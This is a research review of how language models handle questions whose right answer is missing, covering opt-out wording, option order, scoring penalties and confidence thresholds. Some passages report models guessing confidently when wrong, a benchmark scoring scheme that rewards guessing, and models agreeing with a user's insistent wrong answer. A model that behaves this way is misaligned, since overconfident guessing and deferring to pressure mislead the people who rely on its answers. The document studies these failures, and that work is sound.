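Kadavath and colleagues thought their procedure was sensible for the vast majority of MMLU. That can be consistent with Tam and colleagues' results, because Kadavath and colleagues always replaced the last choice, which is right about a quarter of the time. If 40% of the questions whose right answer was replaced became doubtful, that would be only 10% of the exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the right answer every time and screened out only questions with choices such as "All of the above", so about 40% of their questions could be doubtful. Some of the accuracy that o3-mini lost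 on MMLU may be due to these doubtful questions.

In medicine, the second-best treatment is often defensible, so removing the best answer from a question may not make "None of the other answers" correct. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with that option in 100 questions from the MedQA exam and had a clinician check them. The option was clearly correct for only 68, so they used just those. They let all six models reason before answering.

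DeepSeek-R1 lost the least, falling from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini fell from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, and the other three models lost between 18 and 25 answers each. Llama had originally got at least 26 of the questions it missed after the change right, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of its errors. Wang and colleagues found a similar result on another medical exam, MedMCQA, where ChatGPT-4o chose "None of the above" on only 60% of the questions it had previously answered correctly in every order of the options.

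Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medical facts are the same. The research on students makes this doubtful, since people also do worse when "None of the above" is right. No doctors took the changed test for comparison. But whether a model reasons or relies on memory, endorsing a wrong treatment because the right one isn't listed is a problem in a hospital.

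*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tests Jev, a "decision model" that picks from lists of candidate answers. It uses problems with exact numerical solutions to avoid arguments about which answers are defensible. Each list had three candidates, of which one or none was correct. Jev was good at choosing the right number when it was listed but much worse at rejecting the list when it wasn't, especially for arithmetic and purchase totals. This difference disappeared on problems where Jev could look up the answer.

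This result and the better results in mathematics both fit the idea that a model needs its own answer to compare with the list. A model that has worked out or looked up the number 37 can detect that 37 is missing, but a model that can only identify which candidate seems closest will choose that candidate.

Models also reject a list more often when its choices are implausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) compares lists of choices drawn at random from other questions with lists of a question's own wrong answers. Jev and other decision models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of the random lists. With a question's own wrong answers, they chose it for 79% to 88% of the lists in HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% in a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Some of those legal choices may be defensible even though the dataset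 counts them as wrong. Eltahir and colleagues tried to catch choices like these by having a model check whether any other answer was also fully correct.

### Results from 2026

Most of the models in the older studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better. *DialToM* (2026), a test in which models predict how a conversation will develop, measures both kinds of error in three sets of dialogues. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "None of the above" 93% to 99% of the time when it was right, and at most 4% of the time when a right answer was listed. GPT-5 almost never chose it wrongly, but chose it only 62% to 87% of the time when it was right, so it seems to have a higher threshold for rejecting a list.

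Models that answer questions about videos do worse. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that removing the right answer barely lowered the confidence of six of them, and that they gave "None of the above" almost no probability. Tam and colleagues had found a similar result with GPT-4o-mini, whose confidence in its choice fell by an average of only three percentage points.

*RealFin* (2026) removes necessary information from finance questions and replaces the right answer with "None of the above", though "cannot be determined" would be more accurate. Most models still chose one of the other options, but Fin-R1-7B, a small model specialised in finance, did well because it checked for missing information before answering. Several other models chose "None of the above" more often than their written reasoning justified, so some of their correct abstentions may have been luck.

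## How the option is worded and where it is placed

A model that picks from a list of wrong answers may simply have assumed that it had to pick something, in which case a clearer prompt should help. Kim and Jung tested this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, using maths problems from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Each problem had ten choices. They deleted the right one and let the model reply ABSTAIN instead of choosing from the other nine. Every prompt gave a scoring rule, with four points for a correct answer, a deduction for a wrong one and zero for ABSTAIN. It then added one of three instructions:

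- Score only: the scoring rule permits ABSTAIN, so choose whatever maximises the expected score.
- If unsure: "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN."
- If none correct: "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

Kim and Jung had also given each model the original problems three times, and they separately analyzed the ones it got right every time, to rule out errors caused by being unable to solve a problem. The table shows how often models still chose a wrong answer to these problems when a wrong answer lost them one point.

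| Model | Score only | If unsure | If none correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Mentioning that every choice might be wrong helped all six models. Their average fell to 21%, compared with 36% for the scoring rule alone and 35% for "if you are unsure".

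The meaning of each instruction probably explains much of this. A model that has worked out that the answer is 37 isn't unsure about the problem, so "if you are unsure" gives it no clear reason to abstain. The scoring rule offers four points for a correct answer, which suggests that the list contains one. Only the last instruction describes the actual situation, in which the correct answer is missing from the list.

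Changing the deduction to half a point or two points had little effect. No model's rate of wrong choices varied by more than 1.5 percentage points across the three deductions. This is a weak test of penalties, though, because Kim and Jung varied them only alongside the "if none correct" instruction, which already specifies when to abstain, regardless of the scoring. The range of deductions was also narrow. With four points for a correct answer, answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 11% for the smallest deduction and above 33% for the largest, so a model that is 50% confident in its choice should answer in both cases.

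In some of the remaining errors, the model noticed that the correct answer was missing but still chose one of the listed answers. In one problem, GPT-5-mini calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582. The original list included 1.581, which was close enough. When 1.581 was removed, the model chose 1.618 because it was the closest number left.

Another problem asked, in effect, how many people a party needs to guarantee that either three of them all know each other or two are strangers. GPT-5-mini correctly worked out that the answer was 3 and noticed that 3 wasn't listed. It then decided that the "intended answer" must be 6, which would be correct if the question asked for three strangers instead of two. In both cases the model treated the missing answer as the examiner's mistake and tried to correct it. A prompt might prevent this by stating that the question is correct as written and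 that near misses count as wrong, but Kim and Jung did not test such an instruction.

The "if none correct" instruction also works much better when a model can reason before answering. With the instruction in place, requiring an immediate answer raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate of wrong choices on problems it reliably solved from 13.6% to 69.5%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 27.6% to 58.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model needs its own answer to compare with the list. GPT-5-mini hardly changed, probably because it still does some reasoning before replying.

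Reasoning did not solve the problem in other subjects. On a mixed set of MMLU questions, even with reasoning and the best of the three instructions, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong answer to 42% of the questions it had reliably answered before.

Kim and Jung's results don't show how often the better instruction would lead a model to abstain when the right answer is listed. None of the lists that came with an ABSTAIN option contained the right answer, so a model that always abstained would have got a perfect score. Some of Gemini 3.0 Flash's improvement may come from abstaining more often regardless of what the list contains.

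### Naming the reason

An opt-out can also include the reason for abstaining. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with five small models that answer questions about images. They added simulated fog to photographs, reducing visibility in steps from 250 metres to just under 2 metres. The models had to identify the object in a red box by choosing one of four answers or an opt-out, which was worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

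As the fog thickens, accuracy falls toward chance, and a model should abstain more. Fauzan and Surya found the visibility at which each of these changes was half complete, then compared the two:

W = log₁₀(visibility where accuracy is halfway to chance ÷ visibility where abstention is halfway to 100%)

A score of zero means that abstention keeps pace with the loss of accuracy, and a positive score means that the model goes on answering too long. With the option that gave a reason, the models scored between −0.21 and −0.06, so they started abstaining slightly early. With "I don't know", one model scored as high as 0.18. If that model's accuracy was halfway to chance at a visibility of 15 metres, its abstentions would reach their halfway point only at about 10 metres.

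The longer option describes the photograph and also indicates that some photographs may be too unclear to use, which "I don't know" does not. Only one of the five models did worse with "I don't know", so the others could apparently tell from the fog when to choose it.

This may be why changing the label made so little difference on the logic puzzles Ling and colleagues used, where the instructions had already explained the option. Similarly, when Eltahir and colleagues tried two ways of saying that the right answer might be missing from a list, the rate of false answers changed by less than three percentage points on the five models they checked. Rewording the same claim seems to matter much less than telling a model about a problem it hadn't been told to look for.

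*SATA-BENCH* found a small gap between "I don't know" and "None of the above", which also makes sense given when each would be true. Each question has several right answers. A program prompts the model for its best choice, removes that choice from the list and prompts it again, adding the opt-out after the first round. The program stops if the model chooses the opt-out or gives any choice a probability above 90%.

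Suppose a question has three right answers and the model has already chosen all of them. Every remaining answer is wrong, so "None of the above" is now true, but "I don't know" is false if the model knows they are wrong.

| Model | Fully correct with "None of the above" | Fully correct with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3-7B | 29.3% | 28.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Bloomz-7B | 20.2% | 18.0% |

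With "I don't know", Phi3-7B found 73% of the right answers instead of 70%, but the share of its choices that were right fell from 83% to 81%. *SATA-BENCH* suggests that training on human preferences may have taught models to choose a wrong answer rather than "I don't know". That is possible, but a model without this tendency might also avoid "I don't know" here because it is the less accurate description. The effect is small in any case, since Llama3-8B needed 5,066 rounds to get through about 1,650 questions with "I don't know" and 4,975 with "None of the above".

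### When someone has already suggested an answer

The rest of a conversation can change how often a model abstains, even if the opt-out stays the same. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took difficult research questions that four models had answered wrongly from memory. They asked each question again, adding background passages and the model's own wrong answer to the conversation.

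In one version, the wrong answer appeared as an earlier reply from the assistant: "The answer is X." In another, the user wrote, "I'm certain the answer is X. Please confirm it." The models wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list, and replies such as "unknown" or "cannot be determined" counted as abstentions.

Some passages were about the right topic but did not contain the answer, so abstaining was often sensible. With these passages, the assistant's confident reply reduced Gemma's abstention rate by 32 percentage points. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when nobody suggested an answer. After the confident reply, it still abstained on 190 of them and repeated the wrong answer on 160.

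The insistent user had the opposite effect on gpt-oss and Qwen3.5, raising their abstention rates by 41 and 21 points. Gemma's rate hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never abstained in any version.

When a user asks a model to confirm X, "cannot be determined" may mean only that the passages don't support X, and the model might still have given another answer to the original question. Pagadala and colleagues raise this possibility. They also point out that the speaker and the wording changed together, so they can't tell from their comparison whether gpt-oss was reacting to pressure from the user or to the request for confirmation.

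When the passages did contain the right answer, the extra abstentions were errors. With the insistent user, gpt-oss's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 82.4% and its abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3%, but it agreed with the user in only 4.7% of cases. Nemotron agreed in 49% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. The same sentence therefore led gpt-oss mostly to false abstentions and Nemotron to false answers. Someone who saw only gpt-oss's abstentions might conclude that it couldn't find the answer in the passages, although it usually could when nobody had suggested a wrong one.

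### Printing the option or only permitting it

A designer can include an opt-out in the list of choices or say in the instructions that the model may reply "none". Eltahir and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,500 questions about long articles, after deleting the right answers to 600 of them.

Five questions shared each pooled list, so the pooled lists were longer than the short lists with a printed opt-out, and they also did not print the option. Testing short lists that offered the opt-out only in an instruction separates the effect of list length from the effect of printing the option. These are the false-answer rates for four of the eleven models.

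| Model | Pooled list, instruction only | Short list, instruction only | Short list, printed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% |

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, most of the improvement came from replacing the pooled list with short ones. Qwen3-8B hardly benefited from the shorter lists, but its false answers fell by more than half when the list included the option. Gemini 3.8 Flash did fairly well in every format.

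It isn't clear why the pooled format caused so many false answers. The models may have treated the task as a matching exercise, in which every question normally has a matching answer. It seems less likely that the longer list simply contained more tempting choices, because when no answers had been deleted, 82% to 97% of a model's choices came from the four originally written for that question.

Printing "none" as an option also allows a model to abstain by chance. A model that picked at random from four options, including "none", would abstain on 25% of both the unanswerable and the answerable questions. Qwen3-8B abstained on 54% of the unanswerable questions and 19% of the answerable ones, so it distinguished between them to some extent.

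The cost appears in the false-abstention rates.

| Model | Pooled list, instruction only | Short list, printed option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 18.9% |

For Qwen3-8B, these rates mean about 325 fewer false answers and 170 more false abstentions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which isn't in the table, gave about 95 fewer false answers but made 113 more false abstentions, so the change was worthwhile only if a false answer was worse than a false abstention. Some of these false abstentions probably replaced wrong answers, which would make the actual harm smaller. Eltahir and colleagues did not report false abstentions for short lists with only an instruction, so we can't tell how many of the additional false abstentions came from printing the option.

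A second set of questions, from school reading exams, produced a similar contrast between models. Adding the option to a short list reduced Qwen2.5-7B's false answers from 82% to 19%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.5%. Some models seem to treat the listed answers as the only ones allowed, even when the instructions permit another reply.

Reasoning may reduce the need for a printed option. Eltahir and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning and gave it an instruction but no printed option, and it gave false answers to 97.5% of the unanswerable article questions. Kim and Jung gave the same model a similar instruction but let it reason first. On their maths problems, it chose wrong answers in only 11% of the replies they could score. The tasks were also very different, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. An instruction alone may be especially unreliable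 when a designer needs an immediate answer from a small model.

### The order of the choices

The position of an opt-out in the list of answers can also matter. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested this with KoBBQ, a Korean version of the BBQ bias test. Safety training had already made the model abstain more often. Han showed it 1,402 questions for which "unknown" was correct, three times each, with that option in a different place each time.

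The model abstained 92.6% of the time when "unknown" came first, 95.4% when it came second and 95.2% when it came third. For 7.8% of the questions, or about 110, reordering the options switched the model between abstaining and naming a person.

The model seems to have avoided whichever option came first. Han's figures imply that when a person was listed first and the model named someone, it chose that person only about 30% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if position had no effect. Other models may prefer the first option, so this result is not a good reason to put every opt-out second or last.

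A difference of less than three points can change the result of a test. Han had decided in advance that the model would pass if it abstained on at least 93% of questions like these. When he tried ten random arrangements of the options on a larger set of 8,139 questions, the abstention rate ranged from 92.6% to 93.2%. The model passed with two arrangements and failed with the other eight.

Position mattered more in *When No Answer Is Correct*, which tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos, than in Ling and colleagues' logic puzzles. When the right answer was missing, the model chose "None of the above" between 18% and 30% of the time, depending on where the option appeared. It did badly in every position, so placement can't explain most of its errors.

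Testers can average out these effects by showing every question with the opt-out in each position. This helps less in a deployed system, where a user normally sees one answer from one arrangement of the options. Even if the average abstention rate is almost right, the answer to that user's question may still depend on the order of the options.

### Asking first whether the model can answer

A survey can ask people whether they have an opinion before asking what it is. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) includes a similar first step for models that answer questions about images: "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" The model replies only yes or no.

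Another of its prompts asks the model to judge, in a single reply, whether the image contains enough evidence, and then either answer or explain why it can't. The order matters because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. After writing "Answerable", it may be unlikely to abstain, even if it then fails to find an answer. Separate prompts avoid this problem because a program can ask for a yes or no, then start a fresh conversation for the answer and offer an opt-out there as well, but the model has to run twice.

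The wording of the first step, where the model is asked whether the question can be answered, matters as much as the wording of an option. Whether "a viewer" could answer depends on the image. If a street sign is small but legible, the truthful answer is yes, even for a model that often misreads small text. Learning about the model's own limits would require asking whether the model itself can read the sign reliably.

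A first step also can't reveal that the right answer is missing from the choices unless it includes them. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can truthfully say they know the answer, then find that the choices are Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth. The filter on pension funds in van de Maat's survey had the same weakness. For a multiple-choice task, a better first question would be whether the right answer is among the choices.

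*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes a more elaborate check. The model answers questions about its own reasoning, and a program uses the replies to either accept the model's answer or record an abstention, so the model never has to choose an opt-out itself.

In the multiple-choice experiments, the simpler comparison methods required the model to answer, with or without reasoning first. Any advantage of the separate check could therefore come from permission to abstain rather than from its extra questions. A fairer comparison would test the same model on the same questions under three conditions: forced choice, a printed opt-out, and the separate check. If the check did no better than the printed opt-out, its extra questions wouldn't be worth asking.

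Fauzan and Surya's fog experiment compares a printed option with a separate question, asked after the answer, in which the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At the lowest visibility, four of the five models were no more accurate than chance, but their average confidence ratings ranged from 61 to 100. The "too unclear to decide" option was a much better guide to accuracy, because the models began choosing it at about the point where their accuracy began to fall sharply.

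## Telling the model what errors and abstentions cost

An instruction to abstain "if unsure" doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told three models to reply "I don't know" when they were uncertain. On the same set of factual questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70%, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. A tester can set a more exact threshold by stating in the prompt what a correct answer, an error and an abstention are each worth, since these values determine how sure the model should be before it answers.

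### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p is greater than

t = L ÷ (1 + L)

If the penalty for an error is three points, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Ling and colleagues' models were right on 66% of the logic puzzles that they first abstained on and then had to answer. At that accuracy, answering would lose an average of 0.36 points (0.66 − 0.34 × 3), so abstaining is better. A model with an 80% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.20 points (0.80 − 0.20 × 3) and should answer. Penalties of one and nine points give thresholds of 50% and 90%.

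A reward for abstaining can set the same threshold without a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer zero and an abstention 0.75. A model with a 66% chance of being right would average 0.66 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it should answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four doesn't change which choice is best, and it gives 1, −3 and 0, the same values as before.

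The general rule comes from Chow's 1970 work on classifiers. To apply it well, a model needs to estimate its chance of being right realistically and compare that estimate with the threshold. If wrong answers lose three points, a model that is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time will follow the rule by answering, and will lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A bad score therefore doesn't show whether a model ignored the threshold or misjudged its chances.

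### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so the threshold is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that abstaining is never the best policy under this scoring, whatever the model believes. Some answer among the finitely many possible ones must be correct, so at least one has a chance above zero of being correct. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

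A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will get about one right and 364 wrong, so it will have higher accuracy than a model that answers "don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues found a less extreme case on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt stated that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its earlier accuracy was lower because it had abstained.

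To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might earn only three or four points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn five or six.

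Some tests, including *BBQ*, reward abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests have little influence because developers choose models by their headline scores. This is plausible, and two of the benchmarks on their list, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, appear regularly in companies' announcements. But they did not measure how much the scoring of these benchmarks affects training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

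### Printing the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an "open rubric". For a 75% threshold, they add the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and state that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Students usually know how an exam scores wrong answers and guess accordingly, and an open rubric gives models the same information. The tester also doesn't have to decide how bad an error would be for an unknown user.

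They tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models released in 2025. They also tested a simple check for guesses, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the average score per question when one point is deducted for each error. A model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
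|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and the check helped further. Without a stated rule, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28% to 9% of questions but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. Judged by accuracy alone, the check would look like a bad idea.

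With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure for it, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A developer who knew how a test scored abstentions could make the same change without an open rubric.

In all but one comparison, the models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. But when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. The models evidently reacted to the threshold, but these scores can't show whether they compared it with an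 inflated estimate of their chances of being right or just became somewhat more cautious.

### How stated stakes change decisions

Other researchers have tested whether models consider the scores in a prompt at all. The clearest failure is in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions with various rewards and penalties. In one version, a correct answer and a refusal both scored zero, while a wrong answer lost a point. Answering could never raise the score, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

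The models usually handled the same gamble correctly when there was no question to answer. Wu and colleagues presented it as a blind choice among four options, in 100 different wordings, and the models turned it down 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models could work out the expected score but failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their confidence.

To test this, they split the task into three prompts. The model first answered the question without being told how it would be scored, then estimated its confidence, and finally used that estimate to decide whether to submit the answer. On GPQA, with an eight-point penalty for errors, this raised the average score per question from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely helped. Separate prompts also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, although both still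 scored less than the zero they would have received for refusing every question.

Even very large penalties can have little effect on how often more recent models abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, that they would lose up to 100 points for an error. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Abstention rates hardly rose with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Also telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. In Kim and Jung's experiment (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*), an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

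GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on that exam was 67%, but when an error loses ten points or more, answering is worthwhile only with at least 91% confidence. At those penalties, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. The prompt gave the penalty but not the confidence threshold, so some models may have failed to calculate it. That explanation is less convincing when an error loses 100 points and a correct answer earns one.

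A reward for abstaining may have more effect than a penalty for errors. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini questions about often obscure facts. A correct answer earned one point, an error lost one and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Answering pays if

p − (1 − p) > 0.4

so the threshold is 70%. The prompt also asked the model for its confidence and listed principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Removing one part at a time showed what each contributed.

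| Prompt | Questions answered | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without the scores | 76% | 43% |
| Without the request for confidence | 25% | 26% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |

Zong and colleagues asked the model for a best guess after each abstention. With the full prompt, the model had abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right, so its abstentions were fairly well chosen. But only about 64% of the answers it gave were right, below the 70% at which answering scores as well as abstaining. By my calculation from the stated payoffs, the model earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by always abstaining.

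They also tried extreme values. Raising the penalty to 100 points moves the threshold to 99.4%, while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points makes abstaining worth far more than a correct answer. A model that followed the scores would almost never answer in either case, but GPT-5 mini reacted much more to the larger reward than to the larger penalty. It may have taken the large reward as a hint that the tester wanted it to abstain, without calculating anything. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, adding the principles, which contain no numbers, improved their choice of when to abstain more than adding the reward did.

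### Giving the model a confidence threshold

A prompt can also state the threshold itself, so the model doesn't have to work it out. After their experiments on confidence and abstention, Kumaran and colleagues told four models to privately rate their chance of being right from 0 to 100%, then answer only if that rating was above a stated threshold. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

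GPT-4o abstained more as the stated level rose. Its confidence in an earlier run without an opt-out affected its decisions about as much as the stated level did. This suggests that it was comparing the two, as the rule requires, but it abstained at levels that were too low. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any stated level below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the level was about 46%. At a level of 10%, it abstained on 47% of the questions, as Dongsun Moon reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.

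GPT-4o was also cautious when the prompt gave no number and only advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It became more likely to answer than abstain only when its confidence reached about 77%. A stated threshold may therefore adjust the model's existing tendency to abstain more than it replaces it.

The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Because they chose it for producing abstentions, the result shows only that Gemma can respond to a threshold.

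Gemma's abstention rate ranged from 7% to 66.5% in the experiment that directly changed its confidence. A model can therefore use its confidence to decide when to abstain, even if the number in the prompt has little effect on that decision.

### Separating abstention from obedience to the threshold

Moon designed a stricter test of whether models that abstain under a stated rule are actually following it. The main experiment used four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, for 12 versions in total. They answered factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule in the prompt. In half the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

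At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. The table shows abstention rates for the released versions of the four small models and for two larger ones that Moon also tested.

| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% threshold | With the line, 50% threshold | With the line, 90% threshold |
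|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A higher threshold can't raise the abstention rate much when a model already abstains on 97% of questions. But Phi-4 abstained much less often than that, and so did most of the small models when the prompt omitted the line.

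The line both mentions abstaining and restricts the form of the reply. The restriction alone doesn't seem to explain its effect, because "Keep your reply to a few words" lowered abstention to 9%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know raised abstention to 55% without any threshold. A tester who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the models had become careful to follow a 75% threshold, when they were mostly responding to the mention of abstaining as a permitted reply.

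Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, because its estimated chance of being right should be 50% or less. Without the added line, the models broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% in the worst case.

The experiment can't rule out that the stated threshold changed a model's estimate, in which case the model might not be contradicting itself. The figures also depend on what counts as abstaining. Moon used another language model to classify replies, and many of those it counted as abstentions didn't openly decline to answer. When replies counted as abstentions only if the first sentence explicitly declined to answer, the inconsistent share was 32% to 54% for the versions of OLMo 3 but at most 2.3% for the other models.

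With the "I abstain" line, decisions were much more consistent, but a model can easily be consistent by declining almost everything. OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. It would have been right on only 32% of them, so most of these abstentions were sensible, but it failed to pick out the questions it could probably answer.

### Giving the model its chance of being right

A model might ignore a threshold because it can't estimate how likely it is to be right. Moon removed the need to estimate by showing each model a question, its own earlier answer, and the probability that the answer was correct. The model only had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, it should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. It should abstain at both thresholds if the probability is 20%, and answer at both if it is 95%.

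Moon compared how likely a model was to answer, rather than abstain, at a lower and a higher threshold. The score was the increase in that likelihood at the lower threshold in cases where the model's choice should change, minus the increase in cases where it should not. A model that followed the rule perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 small models averaged 0.037.

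Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 seem to have partly replaced the stated probability with their own judgment of the answer, so their results don't test only the comparison with the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, so its failure is better evidence of a problem with that comparison. When Moon left out the question and mentioned only an unnamed answer to a quiz question, the average score rose to 0.182. Wu and colleagues had found a similar improvement when they replaced exam questions with a pure gamble.

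Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers and Phi-4 scored 0.31, so both could make some use of a threshold when they had the probability. But when they had to judge their own chances, a higher threshold barely changed how often they abstained (see the table above).

Moon then tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 75% from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%. But it still did no better than always abstaining at 75%, and asking for a short reply still made it answer nearly every question. Training on two thresholds worked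 better with Qwen2.5-7B, which beat always abstaining at 75% even though it wasn't trained on that threshold.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its chance of being right but doesn't use that estimate to decide when to abstain, a program can decide instead. The model always gives an answer and a measure of its confidence, and the program withholds the answer if the confidence is too low. The program can apply any threshold exactly, but the quality of its decisions depends on the quality of the confidence measure.

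Wang and colleagues found that using the confidence models had stated in words or numbers improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty was ten points or more. To compare scores across penalties, they divided each score by one plus the penalty. On this scale, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

All ten models still scored below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would have done better. Gemini 3 Flash's average stated confidence was 89%, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on average. On the easier GPQA test, the difference was about six points. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated on the hardest questions, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reasonably calibrated.

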